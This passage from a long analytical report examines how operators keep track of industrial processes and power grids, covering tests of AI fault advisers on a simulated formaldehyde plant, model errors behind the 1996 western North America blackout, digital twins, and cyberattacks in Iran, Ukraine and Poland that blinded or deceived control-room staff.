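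With those scores, the program would recommend the valve whenever it calculated that the controller fault was more than about 56 per cent likely. An operator who saw only the recommendation could not tell whether the choice was close or nearly certain. A leak in the tank would be a more serious problem because the network contains only two faults. Their probabilities would still add up to 100 per cent, so the program could name one of them with high confidence when neither had occurred.

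When software confidently proposes an explanation, the operator tends to check whether it fits instead of comparing instruments, and during a flood many alarms will fit almost any explanation. The crew at Three Mile Island held on to a wrong explanation that they had reached themselves, and one from a program that had been right all year would probably be harder to drop. At Milford Haven, the real cause was a blocked outlet, but software that trusted the valve indicator would have treated its reading as evidence against a blockage.

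### The simulated formaldehyde plant

Abbas and colleagues tested their system on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The 47 participants worked through three faults lasting 15 to 18 minutes each. One group had alarm lists and on-screen procedures. The other also had a suggestion box that showed the cause of a developing fault before the first alarm, gave a shortened procedure and recommended an exact control setting. A button in the box blinked whenever the advice changed.

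The setting came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, here on a model of the process. As a safeguard, the design shows the exact setting only if it falls within the range given by the influence diagram, and otherwise shows just the range. This would catch an extreme setting, but not a reasonable setting for the wrong fault.

The researchers collected eye movements, pulse, control actions and questionnaires. They report that the support helped people make decisions, reduced their perceived workload and increased their situational awareness. But they averaged each person's results over the three faults, which hides any difference between an easy fault and a flood. They also assumed that the program's advice was ideal and scored the AI group partly on how closely its members followed that advice, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could recognise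 bad advice.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports the faults separately and adds two groups. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process, and their average age was 25. The analysis covers 87 of them. The first group had unfiltered alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms filtered to remove the less important ones, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had AI advice as well. The last two groups closely match the two in the 2024 paper in size and equipment, so the papers probably share much of their data and are not independent confirmations.

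The first two faults were failures of the methanol tank's pressure controller and nitrogen supply. The third was a loss of cooling control that caused an alarm flood. Participants could not repair this fault from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating until a worker on site could fix it. The table compares the AI group with the group that had everything except AI advice.

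| Measure | Pressure controller fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fails, with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first correct action | Shorter | Shorter | No clear difference |
| Time to recover | Shorter | Shorter | Not measured |
| Number of alarms set off | Fewer | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Severity of the outcome | No clear difference | Less severe | No clear difference |
| Share of people who failed | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

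The gains on the first two faults are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. They make sense, because a program that identifies the fault before the first alarm saves the operator from diagnosing it. But the advice did not clearly reduce the number of people who failed on any of the three faults, and nearly everyone handled the first one without the advice.

In the flood, the only significant change was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. Their response time also tended to be shorter, though this fell just short of significance. A shorter time is better for the other two faults, but for the flood Amazu and colleagues define response time as the time until the operator's last action before the temperature spiked, so a shorter time suggests that the operator lost control sooner.

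Filtering alarms helped more than the AI did during the flood. The group with filtered alarms and paper procedures failed less often than the group with unfiltered alarms. This result is less secure than the speed gains, because the paper makes 96 comparisons between groups, and about five would look significant by chance alone. It is still awkward for supporters of AI advice, since engineers can filter alarms without a learned model.

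### Predicting who will fail

Amazu and colleagues also tried to predict from the control system's logs whether a participant would succeed. Eye trackers and brain sensors can reveal a lot about an operator, but few people would wear them every day. Plants already record alarms and control actions. The researchers used the number of alarms, the number acknowledged, the number of process screens opened, the participant's response time, and the type of fault and support.

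Their better model, a Bayesian network, was right 89.5 per cent of the time. In an average test of 82 runs, 59 succeeded and 23 failed, so always predicting success would have been right 72 per cent of the time. The model caught about 18 of the 23 failures and wrongly predicted failure in three or four of the 59 successful runs. The time a person took to switch the affected equipment to manual control did not help predict the result.

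The model would be less useful in a control room than its results suggest, for two reasons. The model counts alarms over the whole run, which a supervisor could do only at the end. And in the flood, the researchers defined failure as setting off the reactor's highest temperature alarm, so the best predictor, the number of alarms, partly reflects the failure itself.

A second model, logistic regression, performed almost as well but disagreed about which support worked best in the flood.

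| Support | Chance of success in the flood, Bayesian network | Chance of success in the flood, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Filtered alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The way the researchers set up the second model probably explains much of the disagreement. Logistic regression calculates the probability of failure as

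p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...))

and they entered the type of support as a single number from 1 to 4 with a single coefficient. Each step from one group to the next therefore had to change the odds by the same factor, so the formula could not make the second group the best. The Bayesian network treats the groups separately, but each had only 21 to 23 people. Its gap between 52 and 31 per cent could still be chance, and the researchers did not directly compare those two groups.

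When the researchers added questionnaires, participants' ratings of their own situational awareness became the strongest predictor of success. This fits the theory, but participants filled in the surveys between faults, so someone who had just overheated a reactor was likely to give a low rating.

Abbas and colleagues propose a system that would use the logs during an emergency to predict whether an operator was likely to cope and, if not, suggest handing some of the controls to the software. With the Bayesian network's error rates, it would make this suggestion to about six in every 100 operators who were coping and miss about 22 in every 100 who weren't.

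### Faults that the designers foresaw

A simulator can produce only the faults its designers put into it. In these experiments, the same research project chose the faults and built the adviser, so the simulated plant never did anything the adviser had no model for. Other studies give participants even more help. In the tests behind *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators’ performance in process industries*, 11 people carried out 110 tasks, and before each one the screen showed them what would go wrong, which measurement it would affect and how to correct it. That is a reasonable way to study how people monitor a process, but the participants didn't have to diagnose the faults themselves.

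Abbas and colleagues cite a nuclear experiment in which 32 graduate students made 25 per cent fewer errors and took 25 per cent less time when software helped them identify the right emergency procedure. Together with the formaldehyde results, this is fair evidence that advice speeds up responses to known faults. Most plant upsets are probably known faults, so the benefit could be considerable. But we can learn little from these results about what Perrow called interactive complexity, where, for example, a storm, a stuck valve, a false indicator and a poorly planned change to a drum combine over one morning.

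Researchers could test for that on the same simulator. A separate team could choose combinations of faults without telling the adviser's developers, and set one sensor to show a shut valve as open. If participants with the adviser took longer to find the shut valve than those without it, the advice would have drawn them to the wrong cause. Experienced operators would be the right people to test, as with the planted errors proposed for grid advisers, because students have less knowledge with which to contradict a program.

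### After the first session

Each participant in the formaldehyde experiment used the tool for less than an hour. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, explain that such results may not last because people change how they use advice as they get used to it. They may start to accept it without checking (automation bias) or ignore it (alert fatigue). They may also learn when it is reliable, in which case the benefit grows.

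Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects. Suppose a study measured how often operators responded correctly to an alarm and got these invented results.

| Operator's past experience | Tool available now | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the tool | No | 60% |
| Never had the tool | Yes, for the first time | 75% |
| Used it for a year | Yes | 68% |
| Used it for a year | No, it has failed | 50% |

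The immediate effect, the gain on first use, is 15 percentage points. The habituation effect, the change as users get used to the tool, is a loss of 7 points. Adding the two gives the global effect of 8 points, the company's long-run gain. The skilling effect compares experienced users who have lost the tool with people who never had it, and here it is a loss of 10 points. A single session with new users measures roughly the immediate effect and can't detect the skilling effect.

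Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, of which only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. More than half of the trials were in medicine, so the figure is a weaker guide to process plants. It also does not show which way plant operators would change, which probably depends on how often they see the tool make a mistake.

Experimental design can also distort results. If researchers randomly turn the advice on or off for each alarm, even the unassisted responses come from people whose habits the tool has already changed. The formaldehyde experiment avoided this by giving each group one kind of support throughout. Wang and Baiocchi recommend a design in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. This would let researchers estimate all four effects, but they would need more participants for the same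 precision. Wang and Baiocchi also assume a yes-or-no decision and a tool that never changes, so their method would not neatly fit an upset with dozens of linked actions.

### What working plants could show

Operating plants hold much of the evidence that simulators lack. Amazu and colleagues note that control systems log every manual intervention, but companies rarely analyse these records. Researchers who examined a gas production company's records found it hard to extract useful measures of what operators did because of how the company had stored them.

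The figures that alarm software suppliers can most easily produce are also the least informative. A supplier might truthfully report a 90 per cent cut in on-screen alarms. At Milford Haven, that would have left 27 or 28 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or about 14 for each operator, which is still a flood under ISA-18.2. Nobody could tell from the 90 per cent figure whether the flare drum alarm was among those left. More useful measures would be the time from the first abnormal reading to a correct diagnosis, and the number of upsets that ended in a shutdown or a release.

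The formaldehyde papers are more independent than suppliers' claims, but the researchers were testing their own system. Two of the 2025 paper's authors work for Hugin Expert, whose software the team used to build the Bayesian network, and Yokogawa, which makes control systems, helped to develop the interfaces. These interests are a reason for an outside team to try to repeat the gains on the easier faults. They also make the disappointing result in the flood more credible, because the researchers had no incentive to find it.

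A company with several similar units could collect better evidence at little extra cost by introducing the software one unit at a time, as companies often do, and using the units still waiting as a comparison. A single company would probably see too few serious upsets to settle the question, so several would have to pool their records, including those of upsets in which the software named the wrong cause.

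## Digital twins and the 1996 blackout in western North America

Every tool described so far depends on a model of the system it serves, such as a grid, a stretch of airspace or a formaldehyde plant. Engineers can seldom check such a model against a disaster, because they rarely have a detailed recording of one. They got a recording on 10 August 1996, when the grid of western North America broke into four parts and 7.49 million customers lost power. Power had been swinging between north and south, and the swings grew until the grid separated. When engineers ran the standard planning model on the same sequence of events, it predicted that the swings would die away.

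### Six minutes in August

It was a hot Saturday, and large amounts of power were flowing from Canada and the Pacific Northwest to California. Some travelled on alternating-current lines across the Oregon border, and some on the Pacific DC Intertie, a 1,361-kilometre direct-current line from Celilo, in Oregon, to the Los Angeles area. Programmes to protect migrating fish had limited the number of generators running on the lower Columbia River. More generators would have helped to hold up the voltage. Faults had taken two 500-kilovolt lines out of service, and a transformer was down for maintenance.

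Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) reconstructed what followed in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*. All three worked for the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), the federal agency that runs much of the region's grid. At 15:42:37 another 500-kilovolt line, carrying 1,300 megawatts, sagged close to a tree and tripped. Its power moved to other lines, loading some to 115 per cent of their rating. About five minutes later a faulty relay tripped one smaller line, and another sagged into a tree. Then 13 generators at McNary, a dam on the Columbia, began to trip one after another because their protective equipment malfunctioned while the generators were working hard to support the voltage.

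The loss of these generators set off power swings, about one every four seconds, that at first stayed the same size. An automatic control then raised the output of other dams to replace the lost power. Most of the increase came from the upper Columbia and had to cross already strained lines, and the swings began to grow. As the voltage sank, converters at the northern end of the direct-current line repeatedly lost and regained control of their current, so the power on that line began to swing too. In the final stage the swings were doubling in less than seven seconds. Relays disconnected the lines to California at 15:48:52, 75 seconds after the first McNary generator tripped.

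### Five corrections to the model

The western utilities shared a standard model for their studies, built from data each company supplied. In its simulation of the events of 10 August, the swings died away, there was no lasting fall in voltage, and a direct-current line carried constant power throughout. The simulated frequency fell only 60 per cent as far as the real one. Kosterev and colleagues made five changes to the model.

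| Part of the grid | Standard model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific DC Intertie | Two converter terminals with simplified controls | Four terminals, with controls that could reach their limits at low voltage |
| Automatic control of generation | Left out | Added at three large dams |
| Large steam turbines | Raised their output as soon as the frequency fell | Did not respond, because boilers can take minutes to do so |
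| Generators on the lower Columbia | Lacked the controls that restrict voltage support | Included limiters and plant controls that cut this support |
| Demand in the Northwest and Canada | Current stayed constant when voltage changed | Included motors, for air conditioning and irrigation |

The change to the steam turbines brought the simulated frequency very close to the recording. But with everything except demand corrected, the model still damped the swings more than the real grid had, and adding motors closed most of the remaining gap. At three stages of the event, the damping ratios, which are negative when a swing grows, were about 0, −2.66 and −7.62 per cent in the recordings and 0, −2.62 and −6.35 per cent in the corrected model.

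The agreement is close, but the researchers knew the outcome when they chose their changes to the model. They also entered the McNary trips into the simulation themselves, so the model did not predict them. Other runs showed that the grid would have stayed stable if those generators had kept running. An operator with the corrected model that afternoon would still have had to think of simulating the loss of 13 generators to faulty protection.

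### Two explanations for one recording

Three engineers from Powertech Labs, a Canadian research company, published a reply alongside the paper. They had reproduced the same growing swings without adding motors, mainly by changing how demand responded to voltage. They thought demand and the generators' voltage controls mattered most, and that the direct-current line and the automatic control of generation were not the fundamental cause. In their simulations, adjusting stabilisers at just three power plants in southern California prevented the collapse.

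Kosterev and colleagues answered that Powertech had chosen its demand model without regard to what customers were running, and had changed one setting of the direct-current line from 5 to 9 degrees with no physical basis. Their own simulations supported a different remedy, adding capacitors in the Northwest. Both models matched the recording, so it could not settle the dispute, and a utility that trusted the wrong model might have spent its money on the wrong remedy.

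Kosterev was also cautious about models of demand. Engineers can tune these models to reproduce past events, he wrote in *System Model Validation* (2013), but they predict future behaviour "only in principle, and not in detail". The document is a set of slides for NASPI, a group that promotes fast grid sensors.

### Known faults and new tests

John Hauer, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, pointed out that a working group of the western utilities had reported nearly all of these modelling problems years earlier, with the arguable exception of the direct-current line. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the utilities had approved the group's recommendations but not carried them out. Hauer blamed the loss of engineering staff and shared knowledge as the industry restructured. His laboratory was more hopeful in a report on past outages, concluding that better technology might have prevented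 the break-up or at least reduced its impact.

After the blackout, the western utilities adopted the model changes in their studies of how much power the grid could carry. Their main simulation program still represented the direct-current line poorly, so they also cut an operating limit by 150 megawatts for the summer of 1997. Better understanding of the grid led companies to run it with more margin. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that the regional council began requiring baseline tests of power plants, with updates every five years. BPA gave its operators alarms for low reserves of reactive power and for widening phase angles between distant points. One such angle had grown from 59 to 69 degrees when the line tripped at 15:42.

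### Mismatch that changes sign

Model-plant mismatch is the difference between a model's account of how a system behaves and how it really behaves. Its importance depends on how close the system is to a limit. If a swing starts at size A₀, its size after *t* seconds is roughly

A = A₀ × e^(−2πζft)

where f is its frequency and ζ is the damping ratio. Suppose a disturbance starts a 100-megawatt swing at 0.25 cycles a second. The model has a damping ratio of 3 per cent, but the real ratio is −2 per cent. After a minute, the swing has shrunk to 6 megawatts in the model and grown to about 660 on the grid. If the ratios were 15 and 10 per cent, the error would be the same size and would do no harm, because both swings would vanish within the minute. An average of errors over many cases would treat the two mistakes as equal.

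A mismatch can come from a parameter error, which is a wrong number, such as the halved transformer impedance in the regional coordinator's model in 2011. Engineers can correct it by measuring the equipment or adjusting the model until it fits. A mismatch can also come from a structural error, which is a missing or wrongly described mechanism. The standard model of 1996 left out the automatic control of generation, and no choice of numbers elsewhere could have represented it correctly. Adjusting such a model can still produce a good fit for the wrong reason, which is essentially what Kosterev and colleagues accused Powertech of doing.

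A model that was accurate when engineers built it may also become wrong as companies replace equipment, dirt builds up and customers buy air conditioners. Allen and Kosterev (2013), in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation*, warn that models drift from the real system unless engineers periodically compare the two, and that several discrepancies, each too small to matter, can add up to a significant one.

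### What makes a model a digital twin

The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) requires more of a digital twin than being a model that engineers update with measurements and use for decisions. The twin must also mimic the system's structure, context and behaviour, and be able to make predictions. Information must flow both ways, so that measurements change the model and the model's results lead people or automatic controls to change the system. The planning model of 1996 was not a twin in this sense because it had no continuous link to measurements.

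An update may change the twin's state, such as the current voltages, or its parameters, such as how quickly a turbine responds. Frequent updates of the state can hide an error in the parameters. Suppose a tank drains at 50 cubic metres an hour, the model's rate is 40, and a program resets the simulated volume to the measured one every minute. The two volumes never differ by more than about 0.17 cubic metres, but a forecast for an hour ahead is wrong by 10. A fair test therefore compares each measurement with a forecast made as far in advance as operators need to plan.

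The National Academies distinguish verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks how well the equations represent the real system for a particular use. A program can pass the first check and fail the second. Because the system, its sensors and the decisions all change, they want both checks to continue throughout a twin's life. They also warn that connecting a twin to its system can create new instabilities.

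Predictions should come with a measure of uncertainty, as the airspace twin's do. A predicted damping ratio of 3 per cent is reassuring if its standard error is 0.5 percentage points. If the standard error is 2 points, there is about a 7 per cent chance the true ratio is negative. This calculation covers only the uncertainties engineers include. Varying every number in the 1996 model might have given a narrow range of results, none of which accounted for the mechanisms the model left out.

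### Why a good fit on ordinary days proves little

Suppose a region uses 10,000 megawatts. In one model, customers' current stays constant when the voltage falls, so their power falls in proportion. In another, their power stays constant. If the voltage dips by 1 per cent, the two models differ by 100 megawatts. Normal changes in demand could easily hide that difference, so months of ordinary records would fit both models about equally well. If the voltage dips by 10 per cent, the models differ by 1,000 megawatts.

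Some mechanisms have no effect until the system is under stress. The converters at Celilo reached their limits only at low voltage, and the McNary protection malfunctioned only when the generators were heavily loaded. Except during a blackout earlier that summer, engineers had not observed undamped swings on these lines since 1976, the last year with similarly abundant hydroelectric power.

In Hauer's measurements from 10 August, the damping ratio was 8.4 per cent at 10:52, when BPA briefly switched a large braking resistor on to the grid. When Powertech ran the standard model on that afternoon's events, the ratio was 8.1 per cent. So the model gave the stressed grid about the same damping as the real grid had that morning, when a check might have found little wrong. At 14:52, after one 500-kilovolt line tripped, the measured ratio was down to 3.7 per cent, and it was 3.5 per cent after the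 trip at 15:42.

A display of measured damping could therefore have warned operators 55 minutes before the McNary generators tripped, without any model of the grid. They might not have acted on the warning, since Hauer also lists a damping ratio of 4.5 per cent after a 1993 disturbance that did not end in a blackout.

### Detecting mismatch in a process plant

This problem arises in process plants that use model predictive control, which the National Academies name as a forerunner of digital twins. The controller uses a model to plan a series of moves, carries out the first, measures the result and plans again. Because it makes predictions continually, it also produces a steady record of its errors.

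In an invented example, steam heats a distillation column, and in the model each extra tonne of steam an hour raises the temperature by 2 degrees. Dirt on the heating surface has cut the real effect to 1.5 degrees. When the controller adds 2 tonnes an hour, the temperature rises by 3 degrees instead of the predicted 4. When it removes 1 tonne an hour, the temperature falls by 1.5 degrees instead of 2. The error is half a degree per tonne, in the opposite direction to the move. A cold delivery of feed would also make the prediction wrong, but by an amount unrelated to the controller's moves. Software can therefore look for a mismatch between the model and the column by checking whether prediction errors are correlated with the controller's moves.

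Controllers usually correct for their latest error, so the column still reaches its target, but more slowly, and operators may not notice. When the plant is steady, the controller moves little, which leaves few errors to study. Engineers can add small deliberate moves to get better data. After the blackout, BPA started a similar project in which an operator could make a step change in the current on the direct-current line, and software would measure how well the grid damped the resulting swings.

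Small test moves show how a system behaves near its present condition, but not what happens beyond a limit. If a reactor's yield rises up to 250 degrees and falls above that, tests at 230 will show that raising the temperature increases yield. A controller relying on that result at 255 degrees would raise the temperature and reduce the yield.

### Solar plants that did not behave like their models

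Solar plants, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. Software settings largely determine how inverters respond to a fault elsewhere on the grid. NERC (2025) analysed ten disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total. Planning studies had not predicted these events. NERC could not reproduce them in its own studies afterwards either (NERC, *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, 2025).

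To find out why, NERC asked owners which settings their equipment really had. For 150 plants, it compared the answers with the owners' model files and with the shared model of the whole interconnected grid.

| Setting | Equipment matches owner's model file | Equipment matches grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in frequency | 87% | 87% |
| How strongly it cuts output when frequency is high | 40% | 30% |
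| Voltage at which it enters its low-voltage mode | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage at which it enters its high-voltage mode | 52% | 37% |

The models were most accurate on the simplest setting, whether a response was on or off, and poor on the thresholds that matter in a disturbance. These percentages count matches and do not show how large the differences were. Owners may also have made mistakes in their answers, since many had to ask manufacturers or consultants for basic information. NERC did not separate batteries from other plants in this comparison. Even so, a simulation seems unlikely to predict reliably when plants would change mode if nearly three-quarters of the thresholds were wrong. The unknown relay settings in Spain were the same kind of gap in information about equipment settings.

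The usual tests would not have found the problem. *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability* explains that common checks, including staged tests at a plant, do not trigger the plant's response to large disturbances.

Conditions may be improving in Texas, where every 2025 event in which inverter-connected plants failed to stay connected remained below 500 megawatts, according to ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026). But customers' equipment is changing too. MRO's *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling*, from a regional reliability organisation, extends the concern to data centres, which can destabilise the grid if they disconnect unexpectedly. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert on such loads, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), after finding that companies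 generally lacked adequate processes for them. Demand was also the part of the 1996 model that engineers were least sure of.

### One shared model, one shared error

Neighbouring organisations have good reasons to share a model. In 2003 and 2011, several of them had different maps of the same grid and could not see that a neighbour was in trouble. With a shared model, they can discuss the same picture, and an engineer who finds an error can correct it for everyone.

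But organisations that share a model lose the ability to check each other. Suppose two control centres each miss a dangerous condition 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 0.25 per cent of the time. If 4 of those 5 points come from errors in a model they share, both will miss it about 4 per cent of the time, and their agreement will make each more confident. In 1996, many western utilities could have run the standard model and agreed that the swings would die away.

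Tools built on a shared model can spread its errors further. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Any of these tools that learn from simulations would inherit the simulations' mistakes, as a learned model would have in Spain. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, describe a similar risk with language models that run grid simulators, since an error in the code can carry through the results into a report and then engineers' judgement. They want the software to record its assumptions and failed runs, and experts to approve the modelling choices.

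Separate models have drawbacks too. Each needs skilled staff, and a small organisation's model may leave out its neighbours, as the Imperial Irrigation District's did. Two programs that read the same equipment data also share any errors in it. NERC's comparison suggests that copying data between models also causes errors. For the low-voltage threshold, the grid-wide model matched the owners' files only 69 per cent of the time. A sensible compromise would be to carefully maintain one set of equipment data and check the results with a method that doesn't depend on it, such as measuring damping directly.

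### Keeping a model honest

The most basic safeguard is to test the model against every useful disturbance. In the procedure Allen and Kosterev describe, engineers choose an event, set up the model with the conditions just before it, simulate what followed and compare the result with the recordings. NERC also urges owners to get manufacturers' reports that compare models with measured equipment, to confirm that the installed settings match those studied, and to check after each firmware update that the controls have not gone back to factory values. Owners face no penalties for ignoring these recommendations. According to FERC (2026), NERC submitted new standards for modelling data to the federal energy regulator in November 2025. ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026) lists other standards, on checking generator models and validating models of the whole system, that were still under federal review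 in February 2026.

Comparing where several models differ can expose doubtful assumptions. The Powertech and BPA models both showed that the grid was unstable but pointed to different causes, which revealed that engineers needed better data on electricity demand. Federal guidance calls for plant owners to submit both a standard model and the manufacturer's own, but only 7 per cent do, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters’ Information Not Up to Date*.

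A model should also come with the conditions under which engineers have tested it, such as a range of voltages and a maximum number of lines out of service. Software can compare these with the present state of the grid and warn operators when the grid moves outside the tested conditions. On 10 August 1996, a day of unusual power flows, a third major line tripped at 15:42:37. If software had warned operators then that the model was untested in such conditions, they would have had five minutes to start reducing exports to California before the McNary generators began to trip.

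## Stuxnet, Ukraine and Poland: operators deceived or blinded by attackers

The 1996 planning model gave wrong results because its builders had left things out. An attacker can make an accurate model give wrong results by tampering with the readings that feed it. Attackers can also cause loss of view, which means that operators can no longer see the true state of the process they control. They can do this by blinding operators, leaving them with no picture, or by deceiving them with a false picture that looks right.

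Deception and blinding need separate names because operators respond to them differently. A crew that knows its screens have failed can stop relying on them, but a deceived crew keeps working from them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Manipulation of View* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, warns that the deceived crew's own commands may then cause faults or catastrophic failures.

### Stuxnet

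Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. While the worm interfered with them, it showed the operators readings recorded during normal operation. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the same false signals also kept the automatic safeguards from acting.

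An anomaly detector of the kind used in process plants would have had trouble spotting the recorded readings, because they were normal, only out of date. A program could look for exact repetition instead, since the small fluctuations of a real sensor almost never repeat exactly. It could also check whether readings respond to the operators' actions. If an operator slows a machine by 2 per cent for a minute, an old recording will not show the change. Both checks would catch a simple recording, but not a forgery calculated from a good model of the plant.

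Staff can inspect damaged machines directly, but centrifuges also break for ordinary reasons, so a broken one does not prove that the screens are wrong.

### Ukraine, 23 December 2015

That afternoon, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut. Two detailed accounts came out within three months. ICS-CERT, then the US Department of Homeland Security's emergency response team for industrial control systems, published *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), which relies on interviews that an American government team held with company staff. E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, produced *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) with the SANS Institute, a security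 training organisation.

The attackers had apparently been inside the three companies' networks for more than six months. They struck all three within 30 minutes. They took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and used the ordinary control screens to open switches at substation after substation. Workers "watched helplessly" (Sobczak and Behr, 2016, *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*).

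At first, the operators had lost control of the grid but could still see some of what was happening to it. The attackers then erased software on workstations and servers and disabled devices that connected the control rooms to the substations. They had also scheduled some of the companies' backup power supplies to switch off. "They sort of blinded them in every way possible," one of the investigators told reporters, according to Insurance Journal (2016).

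According to E-ISAC, the attackers caused the power cut by operating the controls directly, and the loss of view only delayed recovery. Better situational awareness would therefore not have stopped the attack once it had begun. It could have helped earlier, while the attackers spent months exploring the networks, but none of the companies seems to have been monitoring its control network for intruders.

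Thousands of calls also flooded the call centre of at least one company, so customers could not report that their power was out. Investigators first thought the attackers wanted to keep the operators from learning how far the outage had spread, but E-ISAC later judged it more likely that they wanted to frustrate customers. Either way, the flood of calls blocked an independent source of information. In Ohio in 2003, callers knew things about the grid that FirstEnergy's screens did not show.

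The number of substations involved is still uncertain. E-ISAC counts at least 27 but thinks the true total is higher, and it records that one company alone reported losing 30. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a programme on the security of industrial control systems, puts the number at more than 50.

### Recovery by hand

The Ukrainian companies recovered by cutting the infected computers off from the grid and working the switches manually. Most customers had power again within hours, but two months later all three companies were still running their grids under constraints.

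Manual operation succeeded partly because the attackers had opened switches on local networks while the rest of the country's grid was stable, so the crews did not have to stop a spreading failure. In Spain, the collapse took less than a minute, too little time for anyone to reach a substation.

Recovery also depended on having people to send. Suppose attackers open the switches at 50 substations and a crew needs half an hour for each one, including travel. Ten crews would finish in two and a half hours, but two crews would need more than 12. A company that cuts its field staff because it can switch everything remotely saves money, but it would recover more slowly from such an attack. E-ISAC thought the three companies were attractive targets because they were automated enough for attackers to open their switches remotely. It also warned that the same methods would work in other countries,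 though the effects might differ.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

Ten years later, during a spell of cold and snow, attackers hit several parts of Poland's energy sector on one day. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

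At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the devices that relay readings and commands. The local grid companies were clearly blinded and lost control of the sites, but the sites kept generating power and there was almost no physical effect. At the large heat plant, the attackers tried to destroy data across the company's network, but security software detected and blocked the attempt. The same software had flagged a probable theft of passwords months earlier. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both intrusions, but the warning had come early enough to act on, and the company was still exposed in December.

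Estimates differ on how close Poland came to disaster. A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska reports that losing all 30 wind and solar sites would not have made the national grid unstable at the time. The statements may not conflict, because a local outage can affect many people without destabilising the national grid. CERT Polska's is better supported because it rests on an analysis of the power system.

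CERT Polska traced the servers and routers used in the attack to a group that The Hacker News (2026) describes as linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, but the security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group. The Record reports that the attack was formally attributed to the Federal Security Service in July 2026.

### A heat plant that blamed its contractor

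In August 2026 the agency disclosed another attack from the same day, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs it:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18–25 December | Attackers explored the plant's network |
| 29 December, about 5:30 | They resumed activity inside it |
| About 7:00 | The attack on the control system stopped a steam turbine and the treatment of the plant's process water |
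| About 7:30 | Staff began restoring the equipment |
| About 10:10 | The attackers' last activity in the plant |

Staff reset the locked controllers and reloaded saved copies of their programs, and customers never lost heat. For more than two and a half hours, the staff were repairing the system while the attackers were still inside it, but did not know this. Because maintenance was under way, they assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and they reported the stoppage for information only.

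The staff's guess was sensible and did not harm the immediate response, because the repair was the same either way. But if the attackers had stopped the equipment again, the staff would have been looking for a careless engineer. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the others that day. Proving it took more than three months, partly because resetting the controllers had erased their logs. According to The Record, investigators could prove it only because one router's old software had kept its records through a reset.

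The attackers' route into the heat plant is a good example of interactive complexity. They started from a wind farm and crossed a private mobile data network that a grid company used to communicate with equipment at both sites. The two sites had no other connection. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other, which CERT Polska found was common in Poland.

Attackers also undermine the N-1 rule's assumption that separate failures seldom coincide. If each of 30 sites had a one in a thousand chance of losing contact on a given day, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing all 30 that day would be 1 in 10⁹⁰. But the failures were not independent, because the sites had similar equipment with similar weaknesses and the attackers chose the day. Attackers search for the kind of hidden connections that come to light by bad luck in Perrow's accidents.

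### Why blinding is easier to notice

MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of View* (2020, updated this year) lists more recent cases, and the catalogue's entry on manipulated views adds one that combines both kinds of attack.

| Case | Effect on what operators could see | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Industroyer, malware used in Ukraine in 2016 | It made systems unusable and also sent a false status for protective relays | Both |
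| Ransomware at the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro | The company lost sight of some production systems and ran them manually | Blinding |
| FrostyGoop incident | Attackers replaced devices' software with a version that lacked monitoring | Blinding |
| American water utilities, 2026 | Attackers changed passwords on controllers, and utilities could not monitor equipment such as water towers | Blinding |
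| Iranian-linked campaign against water systems, 2026 | Attackers altered control logic and displays | Possibly deception |

Most of these are cases of blinding, but the list probably understates deception, because nobody can report a deception that they have not discovered.

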